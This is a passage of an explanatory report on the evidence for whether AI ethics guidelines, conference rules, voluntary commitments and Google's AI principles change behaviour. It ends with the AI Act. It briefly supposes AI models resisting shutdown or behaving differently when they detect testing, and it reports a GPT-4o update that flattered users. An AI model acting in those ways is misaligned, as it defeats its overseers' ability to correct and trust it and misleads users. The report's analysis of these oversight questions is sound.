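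A rule containing the word "never" is much harder to verify. If testers try to shut a model down 3,000 times and it never resists, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it resists less than once in 1,000 attempts. At a million shutdowns a day, the model could still resist almost 1,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way when it can tell it is being tested. To check this, outsiders would need the training records and the versions a company uses internally, which they can see only if the company or the law gives them access.

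## Do guidelines change what developers do?

The simplest way to test whether a guideline changes decisions is to show it to some developers but not others and compare their choices. The best-known experiment of this kind found no effect. Research papers, interviews with employees, companies' disclosures and tests of AI models provide weaker but more realistic evidence. In most of this evidence, guidelines change what people write more often than what they build.

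### An experiment with the ACM code

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience to imagine they had just joined a company as a lead developer. About half of the participants, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM's code of ethics, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

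Everyone then judged eleven workplace cases, choosing between two actions or answering "unsure". The researchers based seven cases on questions developers had posted on an online forum, about matters such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. The other four came from an earlier study of business students. One case resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a diesel car's pollution only when it detected an official test.

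The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the eleven cases, for students or professionals. In the Volkswagen case, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code (43 per cent) were willing to write the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not (38 per cent).

But the groups were small. In a case like this one, the code would have had to shift the professionals' answers by about 27 percentage points for the study to have a good chance of detecting the effect. The experiment is good evidence against a large effect, but it could easily have missed a smaller one, such as a code changing the mind of one developer in ten. In some cases the code also had little room to improve the answers. In one, only 12 of the 168 participants would have copied company data to a personal drive to work at home.

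Participants spent only a few minutes with the code of ethics, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a university teaches a code for years or an employer disciplines people who break it. The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured only what the code added to a general appeal. Participants were under no pressure from a manager or a deadline when they reported what they would do.

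*On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* groups this experiment with several others that suggest guidelines alone do not affect decisions. The wider research is more mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies, mostly of business decisions, in which people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code of ethics, and two that found no significant effect.

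In the same study, none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards would have written the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would have. A memorable disaster may influence developers more than a list of principles. But this comparison wasn't randomized, and students who follow the news may be more cautious anyway.

### The NeurIPS impact statements

In 2020 the NeurIPS conference began requiring authors to discuss their work's possible effects on society, both good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers, which averaged 169 words. About 10 per cent of papers in effect opted out, for example by stating "Not applicable", which the conference allowed for very theoretical work. A quarter of the papers on theory opted out, compared with only 1 per cent of those on the social aspects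 of machine learning.

Authors also had a reason to play down harms, because they wanted reviewers to accept their papers. Words for positive effects outnumbered words for negative ones in the statements. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of 300 statements and found some that listed only benefits. Other authors took the task seriously. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. The rule made some researchers write about risks they would otherwise have left out. It is less clear that the rule changed their research, because most of them wrote the statement after finishing the work.

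The ethics review was a smaller part of the process but had more force. Reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, and the organisers sent flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that 13 papers reached the advisers. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors either revised the impact statement or changed the research itself by removing problematic data.

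In 2021, after one year, the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, explaining that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. It included a question on whether authors had discussed negative effects on society. By 2024, according to *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), authors could answer that there were none, but were supposed to explain why. The current NeurIPS handbook (2026) keeps the checklist compulsory and does not require a separate section on impact. It also allows the conference to withdraw a paper's published status if the authors break its code of ethics.

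Checklists are easy to fill in carelessly. For *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026), the Aberdeen NLP Research Group examined 73,922 answers from authors at EMNLP 2025, a leading conference on language processing. In 6 per cent of the checklists, answers to related questions contradicted each other, and 53 per cent of authors dismissed the potential risks or social effects of their work. Some of them may have been right to do so, since a paper on parsing grammar can be fairly harmless, but the contradictions are harder to excuse.

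### After the reviewers have gone

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes rejected papers along with their reviews, so researchers can study whether criticism changes a paper by comparing versions from before and after review. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, found 2,498 submissions from 2022 to 2026 that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns. Of these, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The team traced 446 of those to a later public version and checked whether that version addressed the concern.

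| What the authors changed in response to the concern | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 (49%) |
| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 (34%) |
| Procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 (3%) |
| Methods, such as the data or the tests | 5 (1%) |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 (13%) |

In 83 per cent of cases, the authors did not change the criticised methods and procedures. The team also read the full reviews of 25 papers and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the later version. Only three of the 25 authors agreed to an interview, and one thought peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers".

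The study probably misses some of the strongest effects. If authors abandoned a project because of a flag, the team had no later version to find. The team also did not follow papers that ICLR accepted, though their authors may have made changes to get them accepted. Yet some of the 17 per cent who changed their methods or procedures may have done so for other reasons, and the team had no unflagged papers for comparison. A flag can also be wrong. Usually only one of three to five reviewers raised the concern, so some authors who changed nothing may have had a good answer to it.

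### Ethics staff inside companies

Product teams do not publish their drafts and reviews, so researchers mostly have to ask employees what happens. In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Kenneth Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed another 267. Many wanted to make their products fairer but lacked methods that suited their work. Academics had focused mostly on adjusting algorithms, while product teams more often tried to improve the data. Some teams learned of a serious problem only from a customer's complaint or a news story.

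For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues talked to employees whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These employees struggled to get attention for ethics when everyone was working towards a launch date. Their companies rewarded progress on numerical targets, and ethics is hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships they relied on. Raising a concern was often a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised groups.

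Both studies describe companies that had ethical principles and staff who believed in them, but where nobody with authority over the launch had to follow the principles or listen to those staff. Interviews can reveal such obstacles, but they don't reliably show how common they are. People with a grievance may be more willing to talk, and ethics staff may remember the launch they failed to delay better than the small changes that colleagues accepted without argument.

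### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored each company independently, and the whole team settled disagreements.

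The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, but it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, which a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

That figure shows the trouble with judging companies from public documents. A company may guard its model weights well and say little about how, because the details would help a thief. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence. Other scores are too generous. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92 per cent, partly because companies that made no such models got full marks. Meta got the point for protecting children because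 it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Measuring the effect of signing would have required scores from before the companies signed, and scores for similar companies that never signed.

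### The Seoul commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies made more specific promises. Each agreed to publish a safety framework setting out which risks from its most advanced models it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to posing them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had still not published a framework by November 2025. Publishing one is about the easiest part of the promise to keep, and outsiders can check it with certainty.

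Twelve companies published a frontier safety framework, though Anthropic and OpenAI had done so in 2023, before the summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Those industries have had decades to develop their methods, so low scores are not surprising. But a company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so not knowing what to do explains only part of the shortfall.

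Much of the weakness was in the wording. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, which made those commitments hard to break, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. The scores measure only what the frameworks commit companies to, so a company could be more or less careful in practice than its framework requires. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. At the time, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 were the most notable companies that had committed to paying outsiders to check.

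### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers what companies do as well as what they promise. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, including published tests, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts graded the companies in their own areas of expertise, and the institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0.

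| Company | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger limit. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A company can argue that pausing alone would only give a less careful rival the lead, but that was equally true when it made the pledge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

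This finding is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can check it by comparing an old framework with a new one. The grades depend on the experts' judgement, including how much weight each expert gave each indicator. The institute cannot verify what companies report about themselves. It also campaigns on AI risk, and companies earn credit on two of its ten information-sharing indicators for answering its own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement it organised that called for a ban on developing superintelligence, though a company could decline both and still be careful with its models.

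### Do models follow their makers' documents?

Outsiders can test a released model without relying on its maker's account. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against the documents on model behaviour that companies use in training. It took 118 statements from three documents: OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's 2023 constitution and the rules that Google's researchers wrote in 2022 for Sparrow, an experimental chatbot. A language model wrote 20 test questions for each statement. Sixteen models answered the questions, and other models judged whether each answer complied.

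Each company's own model judged whether its answers complied with the company's document. Anthropic's complied 82 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 76 per cent and Google's 64 per cent. Using models from all three companies as judges gave similar results, so the judges were probably not biased towards their own company's answers. Google's figure is less meaningful than the others because Google had written its rules for a different system. The researchers deliberately mixed easy and difficult questions, so the figures don't show how often the models fail in everyday use.

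A good score doesn't prove that the document produced the behaviour. Anthropic's models did better overall on OpenAI's document than OpenAI's own models did, probably because the two companies want many of the same things. Unusual rules give better evidence, such as OpenAI's rule that refusals should be about one sentence long, without preaching. OpenAI's models did well on this rule, while Anthropic's tended to refuse at length. This difference is what one would expect if a company's written preferences, or at least the preferences behind them, had shaped its training.

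Following the text strictly can also be the wrong thing to do, even when it earns a model a higher score. OpenAI's document told models to respond to emergencies with a disclaimer and only generic advice. The judges therefore failed models that explained how to perform CPR, although CPR could save the person's life.

In 2026, OpenAI published its own test of how well its models complied with the Model Spec. GPT-4o, released in 2024, complied in 72 per cent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent. Some of the rise was to be expected, because OpenAI had changed the Model Spec after training the older models, and it also designed the test. Even so, the improvement since GPT-4o is large and suggests that a company can bring a model closer to a written standard when it measures the gap. But an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model flatter its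 users, contrary to the Model Spec, and OpenAI withdrew it after users complained.

### Which conditions go with an effect?

The strongest case for outside checks comes from the follow-up to Gender Shades, the 2018 audit of face analysis products. The three companies the audit named soon improved their products, while two it had not named still had error rates close to those the three had started with. The comparison is imperfect, but it comes closer to showing a cause than any other evidence on guidelines or audits. It supports publicity and measurement more than guidelines, since the auditors could have done the same work if none of the companies had published any principles.

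The conferences offer some evidence that penalties change behavior. Seven sets of authors accepted conditions when NeurIPS would otherwise have refused their papers, while authors at ICLR tended to drop their concessions once reviewers had no more power over them. But the two groups differ in other ways, since the NeurIPS papers were technically strong and close to acceptance, and some needed only a revised paragraph. The weakened pledges to pause also suggest that penalties matter, because a company could lose its lead by keeping such a pledge and faced little more than criticism for dropping it.

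Specific wording makes a promise easier to check, but it does not ensure that people keep it. The two researchers who scored the White House commitments initially disagreed on 117 of 480 scores, and ambiguous wording was a main cause. The promise made in Seoul to publish a framework was clear, yet eight companies had not kept it. Specificity probably matters mainly because outside checks and penalties are useless without it.

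The case for a named owner with the authority to stop a product is plausible but the weakest of the four. The interviews describe ethics staff who lacked that authority, and Stelling and colleagues found that most safety frameworks did not provide for an executive in charge of risk. Neither study compared the products of companies with and without such a person.

These conditions also tend to occur together, which makes it hard to tell which of them changes behaviour. For example, when NeurIPS tells authors to remove a dataset, it makes a specific demand, checks the result and can refuse the paper. An experiment could separate the conditions' effects. Nishi and colleagues propose that authors who resubmit a paper should have to disclose earlier ethics flags in confidence, so that a new reviewer can follow them up. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its own reviewing. A conference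 with records of past flags could impose the disclosure rule on a random half of returning papers and count how many authors in each half had changed their methods.

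## What became of Google's AI principles?

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of its staff protested against a military contract. The principles included a list of things Google would not build, which few company guidelines had. Nobody outside the company could enforce the list, and Google dropped it in February 2025.

### Project Maven

The US Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Engineers would train software on labelled images to pick out objects such as vehicles and mark them for an analyst. Google signed its contract that September as part of a push to sell cloud services to the government, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

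Google did not announce the contract. In an email that later leaked, Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI at Google's cloud business, urged colleagues to avoid mentioning AI when discussing it publicly. After journalists revealed the contract in March 2018, a spokesman said the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only", according to eWeek's *Google Putting AI Technology to Work Evaluating Military Drone Images*. He described the work as a pilot that supplied open-source tools for unclassified data. The human review did not reassure the critics, because an analyst who reviews a flagged image may be helping to choose a target.

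About 4,000 employees signed a letter that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. Nearly a dozen people resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of the cloud business, told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. The Intercept (2018) noted that the company had not promised to turn down other military AI contracts. The protest got Google out of Maven, but Palantir, a data analysis company, took over the work.

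### Seven objectives and four exclusions

Pichai published the principles six days later. Google said it would assess AI applications against seven objectives:

1. Benefit society.
2. Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias.
3. Build and test for safety.
4. Be accountable to people, with human direction and a chance to appeal.
5. Build in privacy.
6. Uphold scientific standards, including open inquiry.
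7. Limit harmful uses, considering a technology's main purpose, its scale, and whether Google is supplying a general tool or a custom one.

It also listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy.

| What Google ruled out | What the wording left open |
|---|---|
| Technology likely to cause overall harm | Risky projects whose benefits Google believed substantially outweighed the risks |
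| Weapons, and other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people | Technology with another main purpose that an army also uses |
| Surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms" | Surveillance that many governments practise, since there is no agreed list of norms |
| Technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights | Technology with a lawful purpose that a customer misuses |

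The weapons clause was the firmest of the four. It would have stopped Google from building a missile guidance system, but whether it would have stopped Maven is less clear. Google could have argued that the software's main purpose was to find objects in video, and its critics could have answered that finding people for a drone to strike directly facilitates injury. Google never had to settle the question, because it had already decided to leave the project. It also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

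Google alone would decide what counted as a principal purpose or a substantial benefit. It gave outsiders no right to see its decisions and set no conditions for changing the text. It called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research" but also said it was willing to adapt its approach over time. The Next Web's *Google’s principles for developing AI aren’t good enough* (2018) complained the next day that they left "more wiggle room than a pair of clown pants". This criticism was fair to the objectives and most of the exclusions, but less so to the weapons clause, which was specific enough that anyone could notice its later removal.

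### What the reviewers turned down

Google set up an internal review with three levels. A team that included ethicists and human rights specialists made the first assessment, senior technical experts advised on harder cases, and a council of executives handled the hardest. In December 2018 the company reported more than 100 reviews and said its cloud business would not sell general-purpose face recognition until it had worked through the technical and policy questions. Amazon was selling such a service to police at the time.

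Two later decisions dealt with problems that bias researchers had described. In 2020 Google's cloud service stopped labelling people in photographs as men or women, because appearance does not reliably show gender and the labels could create unfair bias. Reuters later reported that the cloud business had also refused that year to build a system to help a financial firm decide who should get loans. Its reviewers feared that the program would inherit bias from past lending, and they put all such credit projects on hold. Google gave up revenue over a risk it could have left to the customer, though lenders could still buy scoring programs elsewhere.

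In October 2018 Google also withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It added that it lacked the government certifications for parts of the contract, so it may have given up little by withdrawing.

These cases are the best evidence that the principles affected what Google built. But Google chose which ones to describe, and without a full list of approvals and refusals, nobody outside the company can tell how often the review stopped anything. Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024) points to five years of annual progress reports, but those are also Google's own account.

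### The outside council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times that year and advise on difficult cases. Its members included Luciano Floridi, who had chaired AI4People, and Joanna Bryson, who had helped draft the British rules for robotics. They also included Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company.

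More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove James because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti declined his seat on the council. Google had wanted a range of political opinion, and its defenders said that a council without conservatives would not represent the public. Its critics replied that a body meant to protect people from unfair treatment should not include someone who opposed legal protections for some of them.

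Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, and said it would find other ways to get outside opinions. The council could not have blocked a product, but it would have shown the company's choices to people Google did not employ. No similar public body replaced it.

### Timnit Gebru's departure

Gebru, who had co-written Gender Shades, co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 she and colleagues inside and outside Google wrote a paper on the risks of large language models. They warned that training the models took a lot of energy, that the web text used to train them contained prejudices and was too vast for anyone to check, and that people could mistake fluent output for understanding. Google already used language models in its search engine.

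Both sides agree that managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. She replied with conditions, among them that Google explain who had objected and why, and said that if Google could not meet them she would agree on a leaving date. She also emailed an internal group for women, criticising the company's record on diversity. In early December Google told her that it was accepting her resignation immediately, and that parts of the email did not meet its expectations of a manager.

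Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said she had resigned. He told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for approval a day before the deadline instead of the usual two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of her team answered that Google routinely approved papers at short notice. More than 2,600 employees signed a letter of protest. Pichai apologised that the episode had led some people to question their place at Google, but did not accept that the company had fired her.

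The dispute over the paper bears more directly on the principles than the legal question of whether an offer to leave on certain conditions is a resignation. Missing references are a common fault, and reviewers usually ask authors to add them. Google's managers went further by asking for the paper to be withdrawn, and they worked for a company that profited from the technology it criticized. Google had promised open inquiry but kept the power to decide what employees who criticized it could publish. The paper appeared at the FAccT conference in March 2021, a few weeks after Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, for allegedly moving confidential files out of the company.

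### The revision of February 2025

On 4 February 2025, Google replaced the principles with three "core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google had removed the section on uses it would not pursue and now promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms".

Parts of the old list survived in a weaker form. Google still said it would weigh benefits against risks and stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It dropped the specific pledges on weapons and surveillance without replacing them.

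James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and international bodies had since published their own frameworks. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to support national security.

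The point about general-purpose technology has some force, because a test based on a product's principal purpose suits a missile better than a chatbot, which can have both civilian and military uses. But that is a reason to write a better rule about use, which Google did not do. Competition also existed before Google made its pledge, as China had published its national plan for AI a year earlier. Mitchell, by then at another company, said the change meant that Google would probably now work directly on technology that can kill people. The Alphabet Workers Union objected that Google had dropped the commitment without consulting its employees or the public.

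### Military work before and after

Two of the contracts that staff and campaigners opposed date from when the weapons pledge was in force. The table draws on The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* and, for Project Nimbus, Breese (2026), *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*.

| Date | Work | Weapons pledge in force? |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Project Nimbus: cloud services for Israel's public bodies, with Amazon ($1.2 billion) | Yes |
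| December 2022 | A share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract | Yes |
| December 2025 | Google's Gemini chatbot on a Pentagon AI platform | No |
| March 2026 | Gemini agents for the Pentagon's three million staff, on unclassified systems | No |
| April 2026 | Gemini on classified networks | No |

Google has said that Nimbus is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work. But Breese reports that the contract bars the two companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. Google therefore gave up the most obvious way to enforce its principles against a customer that ignored them.

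The classified deal goes further than the earlier ones. On 27 April 2026, more than 580 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. Google signed at 4 p.m. that day, according to a source quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Under the contract, the Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose", but the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, read the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use. Google also cannot see how people use the model on a network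 cut off from the internet.

The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) quotes the company as proud to be part of a "broad consortium" supporting national security. The democratic argument for such contracts is that elected governments, rather than software companies, should decide how to defend a country. The difficulty is that, according to the experts Nolan consulted, American agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and have AI analyse it, which in practice could amount to mass surveillance.

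In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, although its proposal had been among the successful ones. Google said it lacked the resources, but Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. If the review was the reason, the procedure set up under the 2018 principles could still stop a weapons project a year after Google dropped its weapons pledge. The procedure did not stop Google from supplying the Pentagon with a general-purpose model.

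### Why the staff lost in 2026

The letter against the classified deal eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures, a quarter as many as the Maven letter, although the company had more than doubled its workforce. Factors other than weaker concern may explain the drop. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that Google had never clearly told staff about the contract and that many did not know of it. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Layoffs had also weakened the threat to quit, and because Google's rivals had signed similar terms, a refusal would have hurt the company more than in 2018.

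Several people left anyway. TechSpot's *Android engineer leaves Google amid concerns over defense partnerships* reports that René Mayrhofer, a principal engineer for Android security and a self-described pacifist, resigned over defence work. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, published *Why I Left Google DeepMind* in July. He writes that Hassabis insisted the AI principles "haven't changed". That may be true of the values Hassabis has in mind, but the published list has changed.

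In October two more DeepMind staff, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, left over similar concerns. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a BBC report, says Kirsch told the broadcaster that Google seemed to have little knowledge of how the Pentagon used its AI and no power to veto those uses. Google answered that it reviews all public-sector contracts against its AI principles and acceptable use policy. Liguori, who had worked on saving energy in electricity grids, urged colleagues to "stay human" in her resignation letter, quoted in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She also spoke publicly despite an agreement that she said barred her from criticising Google for life. Breese credits her with helping to force the company to back down on gagging former staff, but the military contracts stayed in place.

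### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, by contrast, wanted assurances that the Defense Department would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, but the government would not accept any restrictions. In February 2026 the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan says the designation came with an order for the military and all its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months.

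Anthropic was willing to do some military work. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic had entered the drone contest that Google left.

Two courts have reached different results under different legal powers. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, called one designation "unlawful retaliation". Her order lets the Pentagon choose another supplier but not punish Anthropic across the government for its refusal, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two to one. According to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), the majority held that the department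 "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block uses the department considered authorised. The dissenting judge thought Congress had aimed the law at saboteurs and hostile states, not at a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had already moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Claude by September. Anthropic's refusal therefore lost it a major customer without keeping AI out of classified military work, much as Google's departure from Maven had left the work to Palantir.

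### What the pledge was worth

Greene announced the end of Google's part in Maven before Pichai published the principles, so they did not cause that decision. Their clearest effects were on ordinary commercial products, such as face recognition and credit scoring, where internal reviewers could say no and the lost sales were small compared with Google's advertising business. They also gave employees and journalists a fixed text to compare with Google's conduct. Google (2026) still describes its work as guided by its AI principles, but the current version contains much less that critics can check its conduct against.

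It is unclear whether the weapons pledge would have prevented the classified deal. Google could have argued that Gemini's principal purpose is not to injure anyone, as it could have about Maven. The pledge would have made that argument awkward, but Google was able to remove the pledge with a blog post, without a vote, a notice period, or the consent of the staff whose protest had led to it.

Google could have made the pledge harder to abandon by promising a year's notice of any change, or by writing a right to refuse weapons work into employment contracts. Either would have given someone outside senior management a claim against the company. Instead, the pledge depended mainly on employees' ability to put pressure on management, which was much weaker by 2025.

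## How did the guidelines shape law, and what is left for them to do?

Google could drop its weapons pledge in a blog post because the pledge was not written into law. Legislators in the European Union made much of their expert group's guidelines binding on companies through the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. But the EU has postponed the articles that most resemble the guidelines until December 2027. Most of the rules it can enforce today cover subjects that the guidelines treated weakly or not at all.

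### From the expert group to the White Paper

Smuha, who had coordinated the expert group's work, described the guidelines in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as part of "a continuous journey towards an appropriate governance framework". In June 2019, two months after the guidelines, the group published its advice on regulation, recommending that rules depend on the level of risk and that governments ban the mass scoring of individuals. The next month Ursula von der Leyen, soon to be president of the Commission, promised legislation on AI within her first 100 days in office.

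The European Commission instead published a White Paper, a discussion document that often precedes an EU law. It reported that more than 350 organisations had tested the guidelines' assessment list. Their feedback showed that existing laws already reflected several of the seven requirements, but that in many sectors no law specifically covered transparency, traceability or human oversight. Defenders of soft law say it should help to find gaps in the law, as this trial did.

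The White Paper proposed binding rules only for high-risk uses, which normally meant risky uses in risky sectors. Healthcare is a risky sector, for example, but a fault in a hospital's appointment system would rarely justify legislation. Recruitment and remote facial recognition would count as high-risk in every sector. *AI Outlook* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2020) noted that the proposed requirements "echo" those of the expert group.

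The Commission had other reasons for wanting a law. It cited Gender Shades as evidence of bias in face analysis. It also noted that Denmark had a prototype data ethics seal, Malta had a voluntary certificate for AI, and a German commission had called for five levels of regulation. The spread of voluntary schemes became an argument for a single binding one, because a company selling across Europe might soon face a different scheme in each country.

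### What the Act kept

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to European Sources Online, EU governments agreed their position in December 2022, the European Parliament agreed its own in June 2023, and the two sides reached a deal in December 2023. They signed the Act on 13 June 2024. The table shows how three of the guidelines' requirements carried over into the law.

| Requirement | Guidelines (2019) | White Paper (2020) | AI Act |
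|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | People can override a system, or decide "not to use an AI system in a particular situation" | Examples include human review of a refused credit card and a stop button in a driverless car | Article 14: people can override or stop a high-risk system, or decide "in any particular situation, not to use" it |
| Transparency: disclosure | People have a right to know that they are dealing with AI | The same, unless it is obvious | Article 50: the same, unless it is obvious |
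| Transparency: explanation | People can demand a suitable explanation when AI significantly affects their lives | Users receive information on a system's purpose, limits and accuracy | Article 13: instructions for the organisation using the system; Article 86: an explanation for the person affected |
| Fairness | Developers remove discriminatory bias from data where possible | Training data represent the relevant groups | Article 10: representative data, and checks for bias |

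The White Paper's opening sentence on human oversight is almost identical to one in the guidelines, including the grammatical error "helps ensuring". The Act specifies more precisely who must do what. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider of a high-risk system must build in the means of oversight or identify measures for the customer to take. It must also enable the customer's staff to remain aware that they may rely on the system too much. When a system identifies someone at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for the police and border authorities.

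The software firm would have to design the hiring program so that recruiters could overrule its recommendations, and the employer would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. A rejected applicant could ask the employer to explain the program's role and the main elements of the decision. Parliament added this right during the negotiations. It depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so applicants probably cannot use it before December 2027.

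### What legislators left out and what they added

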